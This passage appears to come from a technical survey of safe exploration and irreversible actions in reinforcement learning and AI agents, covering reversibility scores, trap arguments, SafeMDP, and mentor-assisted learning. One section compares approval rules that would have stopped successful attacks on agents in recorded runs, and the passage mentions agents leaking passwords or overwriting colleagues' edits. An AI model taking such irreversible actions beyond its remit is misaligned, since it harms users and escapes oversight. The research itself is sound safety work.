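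Because the falls were equally frequent, the comparison shows that irreversibility caused the learner's trouble. It also shows that the measure leaves out harm. Shaik and Venkataraman call it a measure of catastrophic failure, even though a cube on the floor does no harm. If the objects were vases, a vase that broke on the shelf would count as recovered as long as the arm could pick up the pieces.

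In a navigation task, they also tested an ideal safety controller that used information from the simulator about which states were recoverable. It kept the agent out of the trap at every setting, but at the two most severe settings the agent never reached its goal, although a safe route existed.

### Irreversible actions by software agents

Researchers now apply the idea to AI agents that send emails, edit files or change databases. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action between 0 and 1 by how well another action can undo or compensate for it. If a matching inverse has a weight of 0.9, the action scores 0.9. If the only remedy is a compensation with a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.9 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. An action with an external side effect scores 0. This part of the score doesn't measure how bad the effect is, so if sending an email counts as an external side effect, a thank-you email and one that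 leaks a password both score 0.

Other recent papers treat irreversibility as making a harm worse. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) argues that it makes a harm ethically more severe by ruling out repair or compensation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides harm into a reversible and an irreversible part, and argues that for the irreversible part neither review nor the ability to undo actions can replace prevention. In both papers, someone has to establish that an event is harmful before its irreversibility matters. On this view, the annexe would not count against the robot, and a locked cellar would count only because the robot is lost.

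Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, separate whether an action can be undone from how much harm it does. They sort the actions of software agents into five classes, from those that only read data to those that nobody can undo, and say that the classes should not replace an assessment of severity. An action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it. The return criterion can miss such harm even with a perfect description of the state. If the robot runs over a cat's tail and the tail heals completely, the robot can still return to a house with a healthy cat.

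To see how well the classes work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. They counted how many of these actions each rule would have stopped to ask for approval, and how often it would have asked in 1,209 harmless runs:

| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Requests in harmless runs |
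|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask according to the reversibility classes and what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule looks much better, but all 11 additional cases depend on treating retrieving a web page as a possible data leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated it as ordinary reading, the rule stopped 18 actions, no more than the simple rule about changes. The recordings also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

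The experiments with files show that returning to the starting state can itself do harm, which the return criterion does not account for. Suppose an agent edits a file and a colleague then adds a paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brings the file back exactly to its starting state but deletes the colleague's paragraph. Similarly, removing a table that the agent created in a database can erase a row that someone has since added, even though the database then looks just as it did before the agent acted. Merging the old and new versions of the file kept the colleague's paragraph when the two edits were in separate places, but it could not resolve edits that overlapped.

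## What an agent must know before its first action

Every method described so far gives the agent some help before it moves, such as a list of errors, a belief about the terrain, a trusted controller or a limit on how hard the wind can blow. A short argument proves that an agent that can't restart needs help of this kind. The methods differ in what help they require and in what happens when it is wrong.

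### Two identical doors

A robot stands in a hall with two identical doors. One leads to a charging dock that gives 1 point per step, and the robot can walk back from it at any time. The other leads to a pit that gives no points and has no exit. In world A the dock is on the left, and in world B it is on the right. The hall is identical in both worlds.

Let p be the probability that the robot opens the left door first. Because the hall looks the same in both worlds, p has the same value in both. Over the next T steps, the robot's expected loss compared with a robot that knows the right door is

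(1 − p) · T in world A, and p · T in world B.

These losses add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. However long the run lasts, the robot loses at least half a point per step on average in one of the two worlds. A robot that always goes left loses everything in world B. A robot that tosses a coin halves its worst expected loss, but any single run still ends with everything or nothing. Waiting adds to the loss, because the robot gets no points or clues in the hall.

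Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) credits Hutter's 2005 book with the general version of the result, that no learner can guarantee a bounded loss across many environments with different traps.

Restarts limit the loss. If someone lifted the robot out of the pit at the end of each episode, it would lose at most one episode and then know the right door. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives a lower bound for a similar case, in which an invalid action forfeits the rest of an episode but the learner starts afresh in the next. With N possible first actions, only one of them valid, the expected loss over T episodes of length H is at least (H/4) · min(T, N). For 100 doors and at least 100 episodes, that is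 the value of 25 episodes. A robot that tries the doors one after another loses about 50 episodes on average before it finds the right door, and none after that.

One could also lower the standard, as Kearns and Singh did, and judge the agent only by how well it acts from wherever it ends up. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an agent that must eventually meet this standard in every environment has to explore the traps too, because one of them might lead to a large reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concludes that, in a world with traps, even this weak requirement leads to the agent being destroyed or incapacitated.

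### What the early methods take for granted

The early methods get round the two-door problem by assuming different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What someone must supply | What the agent does at the two doors |
|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | Labelled error states, and free restarts or a simulator | Tries both doors repeatedly and counts the errors |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A correct belief about the transition rules | Stays in the hall, since its chance of getting home is about one half |
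| Hans and colleagues | A backup policy, and a reward threshold that reflects damage | Predicts the same lowest reward for both doors, so it permits both or neither |
| García and Fernández (PI-SRL) | A safe baseline controller | Does what the baseline does |
| Gillula and Tomlin | A model of the system and a bound on the disturbances | Avoids the pit, because the model shows where it is |

Geibel and Wysotzki's method requires the least knowledge of how the world works, while Gillula and Tomlin's requires the designer to know nearly everything relevant to safety beforehand. Of the agents in the table, only Moldovan and Abbeel's can start without knowing which door is safe and work out for itself that it shouldn't guess. It can make progress only if it finds evidence about the doors from inside the hall.

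### Learning about a cliff from the top

As Moldovan and Abbeel noted, such evidence helps only if the agent believes unseen places resemble the ones it has seen. Suppose an agent can practice on a few cliffs with a staircase beside them, so it can always get back up. Another cliff has no stairs. The agent thinks it could climb any given cliff with probability 0.8, and it requires a 0.9 chance of getting home.

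If the agent treats the cliffs as independent, its estimate for the cliff without stairs stays at 0.8 even after a thousand successful climbs elsewhere.

Now suppose the agent believes that the whole hillside is either firm rock, where it could climb 98% of cliffs, or loose rock, where it could climb 62%. If the two are equally likely, its estimate for a single cliff is again 0.8. But each successful practice climb is more likely on firm rock. After three of them, the probability of firm rock is about 0.80, and the estimate for the untried cliff is

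0.80 · 0.98 + 0.20 · 0.62 ≈ 0.91

The agent may now go down, provided it calculates its chances exactly. It has learned enough about the dangerous cliff without touching it.

### When the belief is wrong

The inference holds only if the assumption about the rock is correct. If every cliff is different, three successful climbs are no evidence about the next one, and the agent goes down believing its chance of returning is 0.91 when it is actually 0.8.

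With a safety level of δ, Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee limits the chance of being stranded to 1 − δ, but only on average over the worlds in the agent's belief. If the belief gives the true world a weight of w, then the chance of being stranded in that world satisfies

w · (chance of being stranded) ≤ 1 − δ

so the chance is at most (1 − δ)/w. At δ = 0.98, an agent that gives the true world a weight of 0.1 has at most a 20% chance of being stranded. If the weight is 0.02 or less, the limit is 100% or more and promises nothing. A skier who is 99% sure that the lift is running may ski down at this safety level, and if the lift is broken, the skier is stranded.

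A less obvious error is a belief that has the right average but too much confidence. In the 2012 Mars simulation, a climb that looked 1 metre high on the satellite map had a 1.7% probability of being too steep for the rover. If the map's errors were twice as large as assumed, that probability would be 14%. The rover would still calculate 1.7%, so with a safety level of 0.90 it would still rely on this climb as its way home.

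Considering more possible worlds doesn't solve the problem. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) discusses AIXI, an idealised agent whose belief covers every computable environment. The weights it gives these environments at the start determine whether it avoids traps or heads into them. At the two doors, the agent goes left if it gives world A a weight of 0.51, although nothing it has seen justifies the extra 0.01.

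### Known moves and unknown dangers

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause reverse Moldovan and Abbeel's assumptions. Here the agent knows where every move leads, and moves are deterministic, but it doesn't know which states are safe. A state s is safe if its safety value r(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent can take noisy measurements of this value at its current state.

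The agent also begins with a small set of states that it knows to be safe. It assumes that the safety values r of two states a distance d apart differ by at most L · d, which lets it judge a state before entering it. Suppose the threshold h is 0, L is 1 per square, and the agent knows that its current square has a value of at least 2.5. Squares one and two steps away must then have values of at least 1.5 and 0.5, so they are safe. A square three steps away might have a value of −0.5, so the agent cannot yet count it as safe.

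A new state has to pass three tests:

- It must be safe, judging by the states the agent already knows.
- The agent must be able to reach it in one step from the states it has already accepted.
- The agent must be able to return from it to those states along a path of safe states.

The third test is a simpler form of Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement. When the agent knows where each move leads, it can look for a way back as a path on a map, so it doesn't have to average over possible worlds.

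To estimate r, the agent uses a Gaussian process, which is a belief about a whole function. It treats the values at any group of states as jointly normal, with a correlation that depends on how close the states are. For every state, this gives an estimate and a standard deviation. The algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats the following steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for the safety value of every state, and use its lower end for the safety test.
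2. Accept the states that pass all three tests.
3. Among the accepted states, find those where a good measurement could prove that further states are safe. Turchetta and colleagues call these expanders.
4. Go to the expander with the widest interval along the shortest safe path, take a measurement and update the belief.
5. Stop when no expanders remain or when all their intervals are narrow enough.

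Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the run. Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, whereas in Moldovan and Abbeel's method it was the required probability of success. The agent also finds the whole region that it could safely reach and return from, to an accuracy of ε, within a finite number of measurements. That number grows at least in proportion to the size of the region and to 1/ε².

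The guarantee covers every safety function that is smooth enough, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's covers only an average over the belief. But the designer has to know how smooth the function is. If it jumps between neighbouring states, as at the two doors, the proof does not apply. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding every unsafe state is impossible without any prior knowledge.

### SafeMDP on Mars

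Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre map of Martian terrain, divided into 1-metre squares instead of the 20-metre squares used in the 2012 experiment. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they cautiously set the safety limit at 25 degrees. In this version, safety values are assigned to moves instead of states, so driving down a slope can be safe when driving back up is not.

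The rover's belief gave heights a standard deviation of 10 metres and correlated them over a typical distance of 14.5 metres. Under these settings, before any measurement, a move to the next square has about a 30% chance of exceeding the 25-degree limit. But the slopes of two successive squares in a straight line have a correlation of 0.97, so once the last metre is known to be level, the chance for the next metre falls to about 1.5%.

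The area has a hill that the rover cannot climb and a crater that it cannot leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move:

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| No return test | Made only safe moves but soon got stuck |
| No safety test | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
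| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| No expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

The second and third rows are good evidence that safety and the ability to return are separate requirements. The rover without a return test never tried to climb a steep slope, but still lost access to most of the map.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem, however, because Turchetta and colleagues used much narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. The width depends on a factor β. In the theorem it is

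β = 2B + 300 · γₜ · log³(t/δ)

where B limits how rough the safety function can be, t is the number of measurements, and γₜ measures how much they can reveal. With δ = 0.05 and γₜ = 1, the first interval would already extend about 90 standard deviations either way, and the rover would hardly move. In the experiment β was 2, so the intervals extended 1.4 standard deviations. Under the rover's own belief, a move that only just passed the test could be unsafe with a probability of about 8%.

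Making the rover both safe and effective also required tuning the correlation distance and the other settings. A designer can do this on a map whose true heights are available. On unfamiliar ground, the settings are prior knowledge that the rover's safety depends on, and an accident could be the only sign of a bad choice.

### A belief about the risk of an error

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) combines Geibel and Wysotzki's risk with Moldovan and Abbeel's belief. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it treats its risk of entering an unsafe state as uncertain. It can see which states within a certain number of steps are unsafe, much as a robot's sensors detect nearby obstacles.

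For each action in each state, the agent keeps a count αⱼ for every possible next state j. The counts start at values that express its initial belief, and each observed transition adds 1. The agent's estimate of the probability of reaching j is αⱼ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the counts. It then works backwards from the unsafe states:

risk over n + 1 steps of action a in s = Σ (αⱼ/α₀) · (lowest risk over n steps from j)

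An unsafe state has a risk of 1. The formula assumes that the agent will choose the action with the lowest expected risk at every later step.

Two actions can have the same expected risk when the agent knows far more about one of them. Say action a has counts of 9 for a safe landing and 1 for the pit, while action b has counts of 900 and 100. Both have an expected risk of 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0.09 for a and 0.009 for b. Mitta and colleagues turn this difference into a confidence with Cantelli's inequality, which says that

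P(risk ≥ mean + λ) ≤ variance / (variance + λ²)

With a limit of 0.15, λ is 0.05. The inequality guarantees at least 96% confidence that b is within the limit, but only 23% confidence that a is. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent would treat the two actions alike, because its table contains a single number for each.

The risk over several steps is a complicated polynomial in the transition probabilities. Mitta and colleagues approximate it with a linear function around the current estimates, so the resulting mean, variance and confidence are all approximate. The mean comes from the average world, which Moldovan and Abbeel had shown can mislead, and the variance is meant to compensate for that.

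The method also keeps independent counts for different actions, so practice on one cliff teaches the agent nothing about the next. Its sensors show it where the pit is, but its first estimate of whether an untried action leads there comes entirely from the initial counts. The agent plans only a few steps ahead. If it plans over three steps, it assigns a risk of 0 to the top of a slippery chute that takes four steps to reach the pit, even though the agent can no longer avoid the pit. Like Geibel and Wysotzki's method, this one ignores traps that contain no unsafe state.

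### Asking a mentor

In a recent theoretical model by Plaut and colleagues, the agent can ask a mentor for help at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. The agent cannot restart, some states may be impossible to leave, and the number of states can be infinite. Regret is the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the reward the agent earns. An agent in the pit is therefore compared with a mentor at the dock. Under the weaker standard, the agent would only have to act well from its current state, even if that state is the pit.

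The agent must eventually stop asking, so it has to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation. If the agent follows advice that the mentor gave in a state at distance d from the current one, the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most L · d from those under the right advice. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent proceeds as follows:

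1. At random times, ask the mentor and use the answers to train a predictor of the mentor's actions.
2. In each state, let the predictor propose an action.
3. If the mentor has recommended the same action in a stored state within distance ε, take it.
4. Otherwise the state is unfamiliar, so ask, follow the answer and store it.

A wrong action can slip through only at the third step. Because the mentor recommended it somewhere within ε, it adds at most L · ε to the chance of a catastrophe. With states described by n numbers and a run of T steps, the predictor makes roughly T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and ε is T^(−1/(n+1)). Multiplying the two gives a total added chance of about

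L · T^(−1/(2n+2))

which shrinks as the planned run gets longer. For n = 1 and a million steps, that is about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 · L, or 0.032 · L altogether (leaving out logarithms and other constants).

Because small risks per step add up over a long run, it matters that the total shrinks and not just the average. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper from the same line of work, had already brought the total chance of catastrophe towards zero, but without considering any other reward. The 2025 paper adds the reward. A catastrophe can lose the agent at most about T points, so multiplying the total chance by T gives the main theorem. Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

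T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This is slower than T, so the average loss and the share of steps with a question both tend to zero. To their knowledge, it is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states with irreversible moves. The rate gets much worse as n grows:

| Numbers describing a state | Questions as a share of a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
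| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures again leave out constants. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure the distance between states perfectly to recognise an unfamiliar one.

At the two doors, the robot asks the mentor, who points to one of them. The robot no longer has to fall into a trap to learn about it, but it still needs outside knowledge, which now comes from the mentor. If the mentor mistakenly points to the pit, a robot that obeys has no regret, because it does exactly as well as its mentor. The robot also needs local generalisation to hold, meaning that advice for one situation must apply in similar ones. If it later enters a nearly identical hall with the doors swapped, it will treat the hall as familiar and follow the old advice into the pit.

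In 2019, Maillard and colleagues and, in a separate paper, Kosoy had already proved regret bounds for agents that receive outside help. As Plaut and colleagues describe them, both papers assume a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one. Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor in the long run if it has a finite list of possible worlds and the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

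### Fear of the unprecedented

Ebtekar and Cohen do without a measure of distance between states. Their agent hands control to a mentor when something unprecedented might happen. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. If it gives probability q to receiving −L for ever and expects at most 1 otherwise, its expected reward is at most

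(1 − q) · 1 − q · L

The mentor takes over when this falls to −1, which happens at q = 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of the worst outcome is enough. An agent that already earns close to 1 can gain little by trying something new but could lose a lot.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent never causes an event that a short enough computer program can recognise unless the mentor has caused it first. For this guarantee to cover an event whose shortest such program has K bits, the parameter L must be at least 2^(K + C) for some constant C. Each extra bit doubles the required L, so a 100-bit program requires an L of about 10³⁰, before accounting for C. Their upper limit on how often the agent hands over to the mentor for safety grows in proportion to L, so it guarantees little at such values.

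The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times to learn what the mentor knows. The number of steps at which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any small ε > 0. This bound compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so a robot in the pit would satisfy it. Protection from traps therefore depends on the safety theorem and on mentors who avoid them. The agent also becomes independent slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proof's schedule leaves a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and a quarter of the time around the billionth. The agent is an idealisation that no computer can run.

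### Staying out when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor, who may not be available, with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or acts, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile on one familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from it.

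Liaw and Plaut show that abstaining alone is not enough. They repeat the two-door argument with inputs all at distance T from the familiar one. In one world acting always earns 1, and in the other it loses L · T − 1. An agent that never acts misses T points in the first world, and one that acts even once loses about L · T in the second. Any agent's loss therefore grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two worlds.

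If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, most of them eventually count as close enough to try. The agent acts only within a distance of about log T, where a mistake is bad but affordable. It divides this region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once the evidence shows that acting there does harm. For inputs with n dimensions, its expected regret is at most in proportion to

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (log T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ log T)

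The second term accounts for abstaining on remote inputs. Ignoring constants, the first term alone exceeds T until about 25 million rounds, even for n = 1, so until then the bound is no better than that of an agent that never acts.

The model has no trap states. However much the agent loses in one round, it receives a new input in the next, and its actions don't affect which one. A long enough run can also make up for any loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest inescapable trap states as an alternative way to model catastrophe.
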